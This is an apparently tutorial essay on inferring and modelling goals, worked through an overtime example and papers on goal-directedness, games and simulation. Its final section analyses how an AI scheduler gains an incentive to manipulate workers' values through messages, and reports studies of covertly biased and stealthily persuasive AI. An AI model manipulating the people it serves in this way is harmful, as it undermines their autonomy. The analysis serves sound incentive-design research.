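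This score is misleading in two ways. First, the best β is now negative (about −0.52), so the model predicts that the worker will usually avoid overtime. MEG doesn't depend on the sign of β, because someone who reliably avoids an outcome is as predictable as someone who reliably pursues it. The score of 0.12 is therefore evidence for a goal of going home. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version, which would give −0.12. A modeller who uses the unsigned version should also check β.

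The other problem appears in a recession, when the worker accepts 80 percent of overtime shifts but the model still gives acceptance a probability of 0.26. The model's average loss, which is the negative of the average log probability it gave to the worker's actual choices, is −(0.8 ln 0.26 + 0.2 ln 0.74) = 1.14 nats. A model that always gave acceptance a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of only 0.69 nats.

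| Supposed goal | Score, half the data from booms | Score, 90% from booms | Loss in a boom (90% model) | Loss in a recession (90% model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 1.14 |
| Goal that depends on the economy | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The fixed model's loss in a boom is only 0.01 nats above the lowest any model could achieve with this worker, so if the firm tests the model during a boom, it will find almost nothing wrong. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG applies only to the situations in the data, and leave a version for interventions to future work. The firm can at least calculate the loss separately for each condition instead of relying on one average.

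Even unlimited data from one set of conditions may not show how an agent will act in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives an example in which an AI system chooses between two treatments. The first works for 60 percent of patients and the second for 40 percent. Doctors then start giving everyone another drug, which sets their blood pressure at a level that 40 percent of patients had before. Two causal models fit the old data perfectly. In one, the first treatment now works for 80 percent of patients and the second for 20 percent. In the other, the first works for 40 percent and the second for 80 percent. An observer who knows that the system's goal is for patients to recover still can't predict which treatment it will choose, because the observer can't tell which model it has learned.

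Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a choice. Their formula implies that, in a case like this one with no other information about the patients, the observer can do so only if more than half of them already had the new blood pressure. Economies are in recession far less than half the time. But this is the worst case, in which hidden factors may affect both blood pressure and recovery. A modeller with good reason to think the next recession will work like the last one can predict more, but that reason has to come from outside the choice records.

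### A flexible goal can fit anything

The goal that depends on the economy fits the worker well, but we chose it after seeing what the worker did. If the utility of overtime can take any value in each condition, the model can fit any pair of probabilities, including those of a worker who does the opposite. If the utility can also vary by month, supervisor and weather, the model can fit ordinary noise.

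MacDermott and colleagues recognise this danger. If the class of utility functions is flexible enough, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for pursuing its own actions. Their main remedy is to define utility over outcomes rather than actions. This works for a mouse crossing a maze, but hardly helps with overtime, since accepting a shift leads directly to the extra pay. They also mention penalising complicated utility functions.

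*How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2020) measures a model's flexibility by fitting it to randomly generated datasets. If the model fits nearly all of them well, its success with real data is weak evidence that it is right. The paper's restrictiveness score is the model's average error on the generated datasets divided by the error of a simple baseline. The score is 0 for a model that can fit anything and 1 for a model that does no better than the baseline.

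We can apply this to the worker by drawing the two probabilities of accepting overtime, one for booms and one for recessions, at random between 0 and 1. A baseline that always predicts 0.5 has an average squared error of 1/12. A model with a fixed goal has to predict the same probability in both conditions. Its best prediction is the average of the two, which gives an error of 1/24, half the baseline's, so its restrictiveness is 0.5. A model with a separate utility for each condition fits every pair perfectly, so its restrictiveness is 0 and it was guaranteed to fit the real worker perfectly.

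Well-established theories can have the same weakness. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) reports that a popular version of prospect theory has a restrictiveness of only 0.28 for lotteries with two outcomes, so its good fit to people's choices could simply reflect its flexibility. The theory rules out more when lotteries have more outcomes, so a good fit there would be better evidence. Similarly, a model of the worker's goals is easier to test with ten booms and recessions of different severity than with one of each.

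Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, points out that testing a model on new data from the same source catches overfitting but can't distinguish a precise theory from a permissive one, because the modeller has still used data from that source to choose the parameters. Einsiedler instead draws the parameters from the range that earlier researchers considered plausible, and scores the predictions without fitting. For choices between lotteries, expected utility kept 85 percent of the predictive success it had when fitted, and prospect theory kept 66 percent. Disappointment aversion, in which people especially dislike outcomes that fall short of what they expected, kept only 3 percent.

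The firm could do the same by writing down, before the next recession, how far it expects the value of a free hour to fall. If it predicts a fall of 15 to 25 dollars and the predictions hold up without fitting, that is much better evidence than a fall of 20 dollars estimated from the same recession.

### Hold out whole conditions

To test a model of the worker's goals, the firm should set aside the data from a whole recession, or from a whole region that had one. Modellers often set aside a random fifth of the data instead, but this would put boom shifts and recession shifts in both the fitting data and the test data, so a model with a separate utility for each condition would pass easily.

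A model with an unrelated utility for each condition can't predict choices in a condition outside its data. To predict the held-out recession, the modeller has to link the goal to something measurable. For example, the value of a free hour might be 50 dollars minus 2.50 dollars for each percentage point of unemployment. The firm could estimate this from regions with 4 and 8 percent unemployment, where workers value a free hour at 40 and 30 dollars. The model then predicts a value of 20 dollars in a region with 12 percent unemployment, so workers there should accept the standard 30 dollars an hour, and the firm can check whether they do.

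Keane and Wolpin (2005), in *Exploring the Usefulness of a Non-Random Holdout Sample for Model Validation*, tested models of American women's decisions. Their main model covers school, work, marriage, pregnancy and welfare, with up to 36 combinations to choose from every six months. They estimated it on data from five states with medium or high welfare benefits, then tested it on Texas, where benefits were low. They also tried several simpler statistical models (multinomial logits).

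All the models fit the five states so well that it was difficult to choose between them. Their predictions for Texas differed more, and the best came from a logit model with a separate constant for each state. But when Keane and Wolpin used this model to simulate cutting the other states' benefits to the Texan level, it predicted that many more women would go on welfare and far fewer would work. The main model predicted a fall in welfare use and a rise in employment of less than 5 percentage points, which is much more believable.

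Holding out a condition is therefore necessary but not sufficient. The firm should also use the model to simulate interventions such as do(pay = 240), and check that the results make sense. This check relies on judgement, because nobody observed what would have happened in the five states with Texan benefits. Where possible, an experiment is better. Keane and Wolpin describe a study by Todd and Wolpin of a Mexican programme that paid families to keep their children in school. Todd and Wolpin estimated a model on villages without the subsidy, and compared its predictions with what happened in villages randomly assigned to receive it.

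If the firm has data from several recessions, it can test the model on each one after fitting it to the others. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) used a similar test on groups of people who had valued lotteries in different studies, training models on some groups and testing them on others. Flexible machine learning methods predicted new answers from the same group slightly better than economic models did, but were less reliable for a new group. For prospect theory, the middle 90 percent of errors ranged from 1.02 to 2.62 times the best achievable error. For a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, the range was 1.02 to 6.42 times.

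But the economic models did better only when the new group had faced different lotteries. When the groups had valued the same lotteries, all the methods did about equally well. This matters for changing goals because a recession can change how a worker responds to exactly the same shift. A sensible economic model may help the firm predict responses to new kinds of shift, but the results from Andrews and colleagues give no reason to expect it to predict better than other methods when the workers themselves change.

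A flexible model can also do well in new situations if its training data are varied enough. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* introduces Centaur, a language model trained on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted people's choices in experiments with new cover stories, altered structures and entirely new subject areas. A firm might use such a model to predict acceptances, but would still need to test it on data from a recession left out of training. The firm also couldn't learn from good predictions which goal to put in its causal graph.

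Holding out data leaves less for estimating the model. Schorfheide and Wolpin (2013), in *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out*, note that an ideal Bayesian, who updates probabilities correctly, would do better to use all the data. They justify holding data out because real modellers try many specifications and keep the ones that fit. The trade-off is most severe for a firm with records from only one recession. It could test the model on that recession and then re-estimate it with all the data, but it would have to wait for the next recession to test the new estimates.

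### Goals that nobody can reach

Rajcic and Søgaard object that MEG gives strange results when behaviour can't affect the outcome. If there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse that desperately wants cheese is indistinguishable from one that wanders at random. The same is true if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is always 0 when the decision can't affect the utility. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that this doesn't show the mouse has no goal, since every behaviour would get the same score. They also point out that the black hole case depends on how we describe it, because the mouse passes through different places in each direction before reaching the same end.

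The best answer is that MEG measures evidence for a goal, and there is none here. MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence for a goal is not evidence that the goal is absent. Rajcic and Søgaard think problems of this kind would be easy to fix.

If the scheduler stops offering overtime, the firm's records can't show whether the worker wants extra shifts. Compulsory overtime creates the same problem, because the worker ends up on shift whether or not they want to be. The firm should therefore exclude both periods when it calculates the score, and start offering voluntary shifts again if it wants to know what the worker prefers.

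### Separate ability from goal pursuit

A related difficulty is that someone can pursue a goal wholeheartedly and still do badly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with this by comparing what a system achieves with what it could achieve if it used all its abilities:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance given its abilities − random performance)

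A score of 1 means the system makes full use of its abilities, even if the result is poor. In one task, language models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using measurements of the blocks' heights that contained random errors. The researchers first tested how accurately each model could estimate the height of a single block, then simulated how tall a tower it should be able to build with that accuracy. Every model took fewer measurements when it had to build a tower than when it only had to estimate a height. Most of the models, which dated from early 2025 or before, did not make full use of their abilities.

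Suppose a worker would earn 600 dollars a month by choosing overtime shifts at random, and someone with no other commitments could earn 1,200. The worker has to collect a child from school, so they could earn at most 900. They actually earn 840, which is 240 more than they would by choosing at random. Their score is 240/600, or 0.4, if we ignore the school run, and 240/300, or 0.8, if we account for it.

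A worker's ability to accept shifts can also change with conditions. If the worker's partner loses a job in a recession and can then collect their child, the worker may accept more shifts without wanting money any more than before. The modeller should therefore measure which shifts a worker can accept in each condition, as well as which ones the worker does accept.

Rajcic and Søgaard grant that this approach could, in theory, handle cases such as the black hole. But it requires a clear distinction between abilities and goals, and it may be unclear whether the worker is unable to skip the school run or prefers not to. Everitt and colleagues face a similar question with language models, which may take few measurements because their developers trained them to finish quickly. In that case, the models are pursuing a second goal but are scored as failing to pursue the first.

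### How finely to describe a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard's harder objection, raised earlier, is that the same goal can be described narrowly or broadly. Separating ability from goal pursuit doesn't help with this, and MEG tends to score the narrower description higher. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if intermediate variables account for every link between a decision and a final outcome, causal or not, they score at least as high as the outcome. Within a single boom, for example, "earn overtime pay" will score at least as high as "keep the household solvent" if overtime affects solvency only through pay. A higher score for pay doesn't show that the worker wants pay for its own sake.

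One of their simulations had a similar result. An agent in a grid got a reward for reaching any square in a goal region. As the researchers enlarged the region from one square to three, the score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 16.8, but the score for the best-fitting utility function hardly changed. This was because the agent kept going to the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the true reward did.

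Researchers can distinguish such goals by changing the situation so that each goal would lead to different actions. In the simulation, the researchers could have blocked the nearest squares. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran this kind of test on a language model that moved through mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first. It might have wanted the key only to reach the exit, or it might have been drawn to keys in general. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key 17 percent of the time, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. The exit was clearly its main goal, but it was also somewhat drawn to the key itself.

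The firm could similarly raise a worker's basic pay until it covers the household's bills. A worker who wants only to stay solvent will stop taking overtime, while one who wants as much money as possible will continue. Some more detailed descriptions of the worker's goal will still predict the same choices in every situation the firm can create, but the differences between them don't matter for planning shifts.

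### Whether the score measures something real

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measures such as MEG show how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system itself. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about agency in general in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. Even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees can be described as having that goal. They argue that an observer needs some further principle, which the thermostat's behaviour doesn't supply, to decide whether the goal is meaningful.

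The overtime example supports them up to a point. The same worker scored 0, 0.12 or 0.19, depending on whether the utility function included the economy and on how many records came from booms. A firm would be wrong to report any one of these numbers as "the worker's goal-directedness."

But once the modeller has specified the variables and the data, anyone who repeats the calculation will get the same score, and will find that the fixed model trained on boom-heavy data does worse than a coin toss in a recession. The modeller can also test the choice of variables by checking whether a model that includes the economy predicts a held-out recession better than one that leaves it out. Abel and colleagues suggest predictive power as one possible way to choose between frames.

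Rajcic and Søgaard accept that these measures can be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions and use them only in suitable settings. A model that fits well in both booms and recessions is enough for predicting which shifts a worker will accept.

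## How to model people whose goals depend on one another

People often decide together on things like overtime. Suppose the worker in the overtime example lives in the same town as a colleague, and each wants overtime only if the other takes it too, because they would have company and could share the drive home. A model of only one of them may wrongly predict how they will respond to a new policy. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that this kind of dependence is a serious problem for causal models of goals in general.

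### The two-mice argument

Rajcic and Søgaard object that causal influence diagrams leave out how other agents' decisions affect an agent's utility. To include those decisions, they imagine two mice in a grid with cheese at one end. Neither mouse knows its own position, but each can smell the cheese and observe the other's decision, and they decide at the same time. If the mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other does. Rajcic and Søgaard draw this as a causal graph whose arrows form a cycle. The usual product of probabilities can then no longer be used, and they conclude that the problem is computationally intractable.

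Letting one mouse go first doesn't help much. When mouse *b* sees mouse *a* walk away from the cheese, *b* can't tell whether *a* is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell unless *b* knows *a*'s policy.

Rajcic and Søgaard think this leaves the modeller with two options. One is to use game theory to find a combination of policies in which each agent does its best given what the others do. They object that this requires strong assumptions about what the agents know and whether they cooperate, and that the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The other is to use a nested model, in which *a* has a model of *b*, which contains a model of *a*, and so on. The number of models to consider also grows very fast. They conclude that we can't tractably model goal-directedness when agents influence each other, and suggest simulating the agents instead.

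The causal circle comes from the way the example is described. Two mice that decide at the same moment can't see each other's decisions, so there should be no arrow between the decisions. If one mouse decides first, there is an arrow only from its decision to the other's. Neither version contains a causal circle, although the mice still have to think about each other.

### Treat the colleague as part of the environment

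Suppose that in a boom both workers value a free hour at 40 dollars, so either would be 40 dollars worse off taking the usual shift alone. If each other's company and the shared drive are together worth 60 dollars to each of them, both are 20 dollars better off when they take the shift together.

| Gain to worker, gain to colleague | Colleague accepts | Colleague refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Worker accepts | $20, $20 | −$40, $0 |
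| Worker refuses | $0, −$40 | $0, $0 |

The simplest model is still a single-agent causal influence diagram, with the colleague's choice as a chance variable and an arrow from it to the worker's utility. Such a diagram can include other people's decisions as long as the modeller can give their probabilities. Koller and Milch (2001) point out in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* that once we fix someone's policy, their decision works exactly like a chance variable. If the colleague accepts 30 percent of shifts, the worker's expected gain from accepting is 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 40, or −22 dollars, so the model predicts that the worker will refuse. The worker should accept only if the colleague's probability of accepting is above two thirds.

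The single-agent diagram is good enough for predicting next week's shifts under the current arrangements, or for measuring how well a supposed goal fits past records. It can fail when the firm introduces a policy that the colleague responds to. Suppose the firm offers only the colleague a 50-dollar bonus for each overtime shift. The colleague now gains 10 dollars even when working alone, and so accepts. The worker hears about the bonus, expects the colleague to be there, and accepts too. The diagram still gives the colleague a 30 percent chance of accepting, so it wrongly predicts that the worker will refuse.

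Assuming that other people's behaviour is fixed can even get the direction of a policy's effect wrong. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, give an example from British home insurance, where firms attracted new customers with low prices and charged more at renewal. The regulator proposed that firms charge new and existing customers the same, and expected customers to be better off on average. In the paper's model, two firms compete for customers. Switching costs a customer 38 pounds, and 28 percent of customers never switch. Before the rule, both firms charge 206 pounds to new customers and 244 pounds at renewal. After it, one firm charges everyone 288 pounds and the other charges everyone 250 pounds, because they make more from customers who won't leave than they would by competing for the rest. The average customer is about 29 pounds worse off. If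 the regulator also removes the cost of switching, both firms charge 224 pounds and the average customer is 20 pounds better off than before the rule.

Hammond and colleagues emphasise that this model is highly simplified, and it assumes the firms set their prices optimally. But a model that kept the firms' pricing rules fixed could not have predicted the price rise.

### Put both workers in one diagram

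Koller and Milch introduced the multi-agent influence diagram, which gives each person their own decision and utility variables. The overtime diagram has two decisions and two utilities, with an arrow from each decision to each utility. No arrow connects the decisions, because the workers reply at the same time. Like any causal influence diagram, it has no loops.

The loop appears in a separate graph that contains only the decisions, which Koller and Milch call the relevance graph. An arrow runs from one decision to another if the first person needs to know the second person's policy to choose their own. Each worker needs to know the other's policy, so arrows run in both directions. The modeller therefore has to work out both policies together, but the cycle is not causal, since neither reply causes the other.

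To do this, the modeller looks for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. The table has three equilibria, in which both workers accept, both refuse, or each accepts with probability 2/3. In the third, the expected gain from accepting is 2/3 × 20 − 1/3 × 40 = 0, so neither worker has a reason to change. We can find all three by hand even though the relevance graph is cyclic.

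The problem becomes easier still if the scheduling app shows the colleague the worker's reply before the colleague answers. The colleague can then copy that reply without knowing the worker's policy. One of the arrows in the relevance graph disappears, so we can solve the colleague's decision first. The worker sees that accepting will lead the colleague to accept too, for a gain of 20 dollars, and so accepts. A firm that wants to fill its shifts could therefore ask the workers one after the other.

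Rajcic and Søgaard are right that observing a decision isn't always enough. Koller and Milch describe a card game in which one player looks at a card and bets, and the other sees only the bet. The second player has to know when the first one bluffs to learn anything about the card. Similarly, if the worker has heard from a supervisor how hard the shift will be, the colleague needs to know whether the worker accepts only easy shifts.

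For larger groups, Koller and Milch divide the relevance graph into clusters of decisions that all depend on each other, directly or indirectly, and solve one cluster at a time. They tested this on a game in which landowners along a new road choose what to build and care about what their neighbours build. Each cluster contained only two owners, on opposite sides of the road. With 34 owners, the full game tree would have 3⁶⁸ endpoints, but their program found an equilibrium in about an hour and 21 minutes on 2001 hardware. Solving time grew polynomially with the number of owners.

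The total number of decisions therefore matters less than the size of the largest cluster. If 34 workers commute in pairs and care only about their own partner, the firm has 17 small problems to solve. If all of them care about exactly who else is coming, there are 2³⁴ possible combinations of replies, or about 17 billion. Rajcic and Søgaard have this kind of case in mind, but even here the modeller may be able to simplify. If the workers have the same tastes and care only about how many others come, there are only 35 possible totals to consider. *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011) also uses the structure within a cluster to speed up the calculation. The firm may not need an exact equilibrium, since real workers often settle for a choice nearly as good as the best one. Hammond and colleagues show how to include this in the model.

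### Why overtime can outlast a recession

Having several equilibria is a bigger problem for the firm than calculating them. When the workers reply at the same time in a boom, both accepting and both refusing are equilibria, and the model doesn't determine which will happen. Hammond and colleagues suggest calculating the answer for every equilibrium and reporting either all the answers or the highest and lowest. This acknowledges the uncertainty, but a forecast ranging from no overtime to full attendance is of little use for planning shifts.

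Past conditions may determine which equilibrium the workers reach. In a recession, when a free hour is worth only 20 dollars, each worker gains 40 dollars by taking a shift alone and 100 dollars by taking it with the other, so both accept. When the boom returns and a free hour is worth 40 dollars again, each still gains 20 dollars as long as the other keeps coming, so the overtime could continue for years.

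This looks just like a preference state with a long memory in the shift records, even though both workers' goals returned to normal immediately. The firm can tell the two apart by asking the worker what the lowest pay is that they would accept for a shift without the colleague. The answer should be 160 dollars if a free hour is worth 40 dollars to the worker again, and lower if the recession has had a lasting effect on the worker's goal.

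### Model what each worker expects

Interactive influence diagrams represent a decision from the point of view of one person, who has to predict what another will do. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) explains that the other person's decision becomes a chance variable whose probabilities come from a set of candidate models of that person. *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (Zeng and Doshi, 2014) describes the version for repeated decisions. Each candidate model specifies the other person's beliefs, options, observations and utilities. It may also contain that person's own models of the first person, but the nesting must be finite.

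Suppose the worker thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the colleague expects to be alone and will refuse, and a 30 percent chance that the colleague expects company and will accept. The worker's expected gain from accepting is again −22 dollars, so the worker refuses. By next month, the colleague will have seen whether the worker turned up, and may have different expectations. The worker has to keep a candidate model of the colleague for each way those expectations could have changed. If there are |M| candidate models now, |A| actions and |Ω| possible observations, there can be up to |M| × |A| × |Ω| candidates in the next period. Here, two candidates can become 8 after a month, 32 after two months and more than 33 million after a year.

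Most of these candidates are redundant. Zeng and Doshi merge the ones that predict the same behaviour, and prove that this leaves the best policy unchanged. For a single shift, the prediction depends only on whether the colleague thinks the worker's chance of accepting is above or below two thirds, so the 33 million candidates reduce to two groups, apart from any exactly on the borderline. Over several months, the modeller needs more groups, because two candidates that both predict a refusal today might predict different responses to seeing the worker on shift. Zeng and Doshi also propose merging candidates that predict the same action in the current period, even if their later predictions differ. This never requires more groups than there are actions, but it usually introduces some error.

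Rajcic and Søgaard think that nesting models also makes the problem intractable. But they cite evidence that people don't reason about each other beyond two or three levels, so a model of people needs no more levels than that. In the overtime example, one or two are enough. If the worker expects a colleague to accept 30 percent of the time, the worker refuses. A colleague who anticipates this also refuses, and further levels of reasoning don't change either decision.

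Coming up with the right candidates may be harder. *Diversifying Agent's Behaviors in Interactive Decision Models* (2022) identifies this as an obstacle when the other agent's behaviour is unknown. If the colleague is saving for a wedding and will take every shift available, a worker who has considered only the two candidates above will misread what the colleague does, and more computing power wouldn't fix this.

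### When other people change the goal itself

Other people can affect how good an option is for someone, or they can affect what that person wants. Rajcic and Søgaard don't separate these clearly. They claim that social conditions change what people want, but the two mice in their example want cheese throughout, so the example only shows how others can affect how good an option is.

Game-theoretic diagrams are designed for strategic dependence, in which people's goals stay the same but their best action changes. Modellers usually give each person a fixed utility function. *Identifying reasoning patterns in games* (2012) defines even "manipulation" as getting someone to do what you want by affecting the utility they will receive, much as the firm did with its bonus. It doesn't involve changing what they value. Zeng and Doshi's method likewise updates the other person's beliefs and assumes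 that their utilities are known.

Suppose the worker watches the colleague take overtime for a year and buy a new car, and as a result comes to value a free hour at 25 dollars instead of 40. Working a shift alone now leaves the worker 20 dollars better off (120 − 100). The firm can find out whether the worker's goal has changed when the colleague goes on leave. A worker who came only for the company and the drive home will stop taking shifts, while one whose goal has changed will continue. To learn whether the colleague caused the change, the firm would also have to pair workers at random, because friends often have similar tastes and live through the same recession.

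To model this influence, we can give each worker a preference state θ and draw an arrow from each worker's choice to the other's θ in the following month. One worker's choice in March affects the other's θ in April, which affects the other's choice that month, which affects the first worker's θ in May. The influence is mutual, but there is no causal cycle because the arrows only run forwards in time. This makes the graph larger, since a model of two workers over a year needs 24 choices and 24 preference states. The time steps also have to be short enough to put causes and their effects in different periods. If the workers can talk each other into overtime during one lunch break, a model with monthly steps will contain a cycle again.

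A model with time steps also needs a rule for how people adjust to each other. Suppose both workers' goals are fixed, and each chooses the best reply to what the other did last month. If the worker accepted and the colleague refused, they will swap choices this month, swap back the next, and never share a drive home. No equilibrium of the original game predicts this alternation. The example illustrates that people's goals alone don't determine what a group will do, though real workers would probably notice the pattern and talk to each other.

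### Simulate the workers

Rajcic and Søgaard recommend simulating agents in a realistic environment and observing what behaviour emerges, without first defining the agents' goals. They are mainly concerned with checking whether AI systems are safe, but a firm could use the same approach to study its workers. This would spare the firm from solving for an equilibrium. If 34 workers each make one decision a month, simulating a year takes only 408 decisions, and it could reveal patterns nobody thought to look for, such as the swapping.

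But the simulation needs a rule for how each worker decides. If the rule is to accept whenever the expected gain is positive, the modeller has put a utility function back into the model. One alternative is to simulate the workers with language models. The modeller then doesn't have to write down any goals, but must check that the simulated workers' goals match those of the real workers.

Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) ran this kind of check in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*. They created 1,238 simulated people, each with the background and values of a real respondent to the World Values Survey. The values were measured on two scales that Inglehart helped to develop, one from traditional to secular and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. The simulated people held 3,895 conversations on topics such as remote work and attendance rules in busy seasons.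 After each conversation, they stored a summary that influenced what they said later. The researchers repeated the simulation with three language models and had another language model judge which values each simulated person expressed.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed their assigned values in the first two conversations | 44% | 45% | 32% |
| Values drifted later | 2% | 4% | 6% |
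| Traditional and survival-oriented (10% at the start) | 18% | 37% | 39% |
| Moderate on both scales (20% at the start) | 13% | 8% | 7% |

The first two rows use the stricter of the paper's two scoring rules. Most of the simulated people had the wrong values from the beginning and kept them, so a firm that checked only for drift would find the simulations stable and miss the errors. The errors also didn't cancel out across the population, since people with moderate values became much rarer. A firm's simulation could therefore include too few workers who are undecided about overtime, the ones most likely to change their minds in a recession.

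The simulations were especially unreliable when the simulated people tried to persuade each other. Those the researchers told to be persuasive had three to five times the odds of failing to express their assigned values. This is a serious weakness for studying how colleagues influence each other's goals. Leaving out personal details such as age and religion seemed to help. In a smaller test without those details, with 82 simulated people, 71 percent of those simulated by GPT-4o expressed their assigned values.

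Atif and colleagues treat these percentages as approximate, because judging values from a conversation is subjective. None of the three language models is close to the best available at the end of 2026, so newer ones may do better, but a firm would need to test this before relying on it. Atif and colleagues also didn't simulate a recession or any other change in conditions, and they don't claim that values in their simulations change over time as real people's do.

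Rajcic and Søgaard also concede that the population being simulated keeps changing. They note that a simulation based on how people use AI agents today may not be relevant later. A firm's workforce changes too, so the firm can't rely on a simulation just because it once matched its workers. This is no reason to prefer diagrams to simulations, since a game diagram with numbers from one boom goes out of date just as easily. But before using a simulation to plan for a recession, the firm should check that the simulated workers give the same answers as its current staff, and test the simulation on a held-out recession, as it would any other model.

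## What to do when an AI system can change the goals it serves

A scheduler can influence what a worker wants, as a colleague can. The firm has little control over what colleagues tell each other, but it chooses what the scheduler's reward depends on. It can therefore avoid rewarding the scheduler for changing workers' goals, although the scheduler will still have some influence on them.

### Look for a path through the worker's goal

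The model with a preference state, described earlier, lets the scheduler's actions affect the worker's θ. To find the scheduler's incentives, the modeller draws an influence diagram for the scheduler. The scheduler's action is the decision, the worker's replies to offers are chance variables, and utility is the number of overtime shifts the worker accepts. Arrows run from the action to θ, from θ to the replies, and from the replies to utility. Another arrow runs directly from the action to the replies, because some shifts are more convenient than others.

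Suppose the scheduler has 10 shifts to offer the worker in a boom month. It can choose shifts that come directly after the worker's normal hours, which saves a trip, so each takes up 3.5 hours of free time instead of 4. It can also send daily messages praising staff who put work before their evenings. We assume these messages lower the value the worker places on a free hour from 40 dollars to 30. By the earlier formula for noisy choice, with the same β of about 0.055, the worker accepts an average of 1 in 10 ordinary shifts and 2.5 in 10 convenient ones. With the messages, these figures rise to 5 and 7. A scheduler that learns by trial and error will end up offering convenient shifts and sending the messages.

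An instrumental control incentive is a system's reason to influence a variable because doing so raises its utility. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines it by supposing that the system follows its best policy but the variable X has the value it would have had after some other action *d*, while everything else stays the same. The system has an incentive to control X if this changes the expected utility, E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U], for every optimal policy. The scheduler's best policy brings 7 accepted shifts. If θ were what it would have been without the messages, the same policy would bring only 2.5, so the scheduler has an incentive to control θ.

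The modeller can also check for such incentives without numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to a utility. The path from the action through θ and the replies to utility meets this condition. No such path runs through the economy, because the scheduler's actions don't affect it. The earlier test that Everitt and colleagues published in 2019 would have flagged the economy too, since it covers any variable that would be useful to control, even one the system can't affect.

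A path shows only that an incentive is possible. Its strength depends on how much the messages change the worker and how far ahead the scheduler plans. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains that intention concerns the reasons behind the policy a system chose, while an incentive concerns what the best policies would gain from control. For example, a scheduler that hasn't yet learned that the messages change the worker has an incentive to use them that way but doesn't intend to.

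### What AI systems have changed in experiments

Experiments provide good evidence that AI systems can change people's minds, but most have measured beliefs or opinions, not goals. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the others had a GPT-3-based writing assistant secretly set up to favour one side or the other. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone. The favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical assistant shifted them by 0.19 in the other direction.

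People's writing leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, so arguments that built up over time probably don't explain the whole effect. Few people noticed the bias. Even among those whose views the assistant contradicted, only 30 percent said its suggestions were unbalanced. But the question was about the effects of social media, and people can change their minds about that without changing what they want.

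The research on conspiracy theories is even more clearly about belief. Costello and colleagues reported in 2024 that conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. A follow-up, *Just the Facts* (2026), tested why these conversations work. The effect survived when the AI disclosed that it was trying to persuade, when the researchers told it to inform rather than persuade, and when its replies were half as long. It fell substantially only when the AI had to persuade without facts or arguments. A modeller should therefore draw this arrow from the AI to the person's beliefs. True information about layoffs would affect a worker in the same way.

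Personal information can make an AI more persuasive. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81.7 percent higher than in a debate with a human. That would raise a 50 percent probability to about 65 percent. Without the information, the odds were 21.3 percent higher, a difference that could have been due to chance.

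These studies all put people into a conversation on the topic. Velez and colleagues instead tested a chatbot that people used for their own purposes. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions of it for eight weeks. One version argued against the user's position on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. This shifted attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations. Among people who had been using the normal version, a single openly persuasive conversation at the end shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations.

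One reason for the small effect is that 40 percent of the people with the stealthy version never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. But even if the whole effect came from the other 60 percent, most of whom had just a few such conversations, it would be only about 0.06 standard deviations among them. This is little reassurance for a firm whose scheduler regularly contacts workers about overtime and doesn't have to wait for the subject to come up. Support for basic income is also closer to a goal than a belief about conspiracies is, although it may change because people have learned something about what the policy would do.

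In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), people rated the immorality of behaviour in four scenarios, and a chatbot then argued for a stricter or more lenient view. Their ratings changed, and the change was still present 14 days later. The paper describes this as a change in core moral values, but someone can judge a particular case differently without changing what they care about in general.

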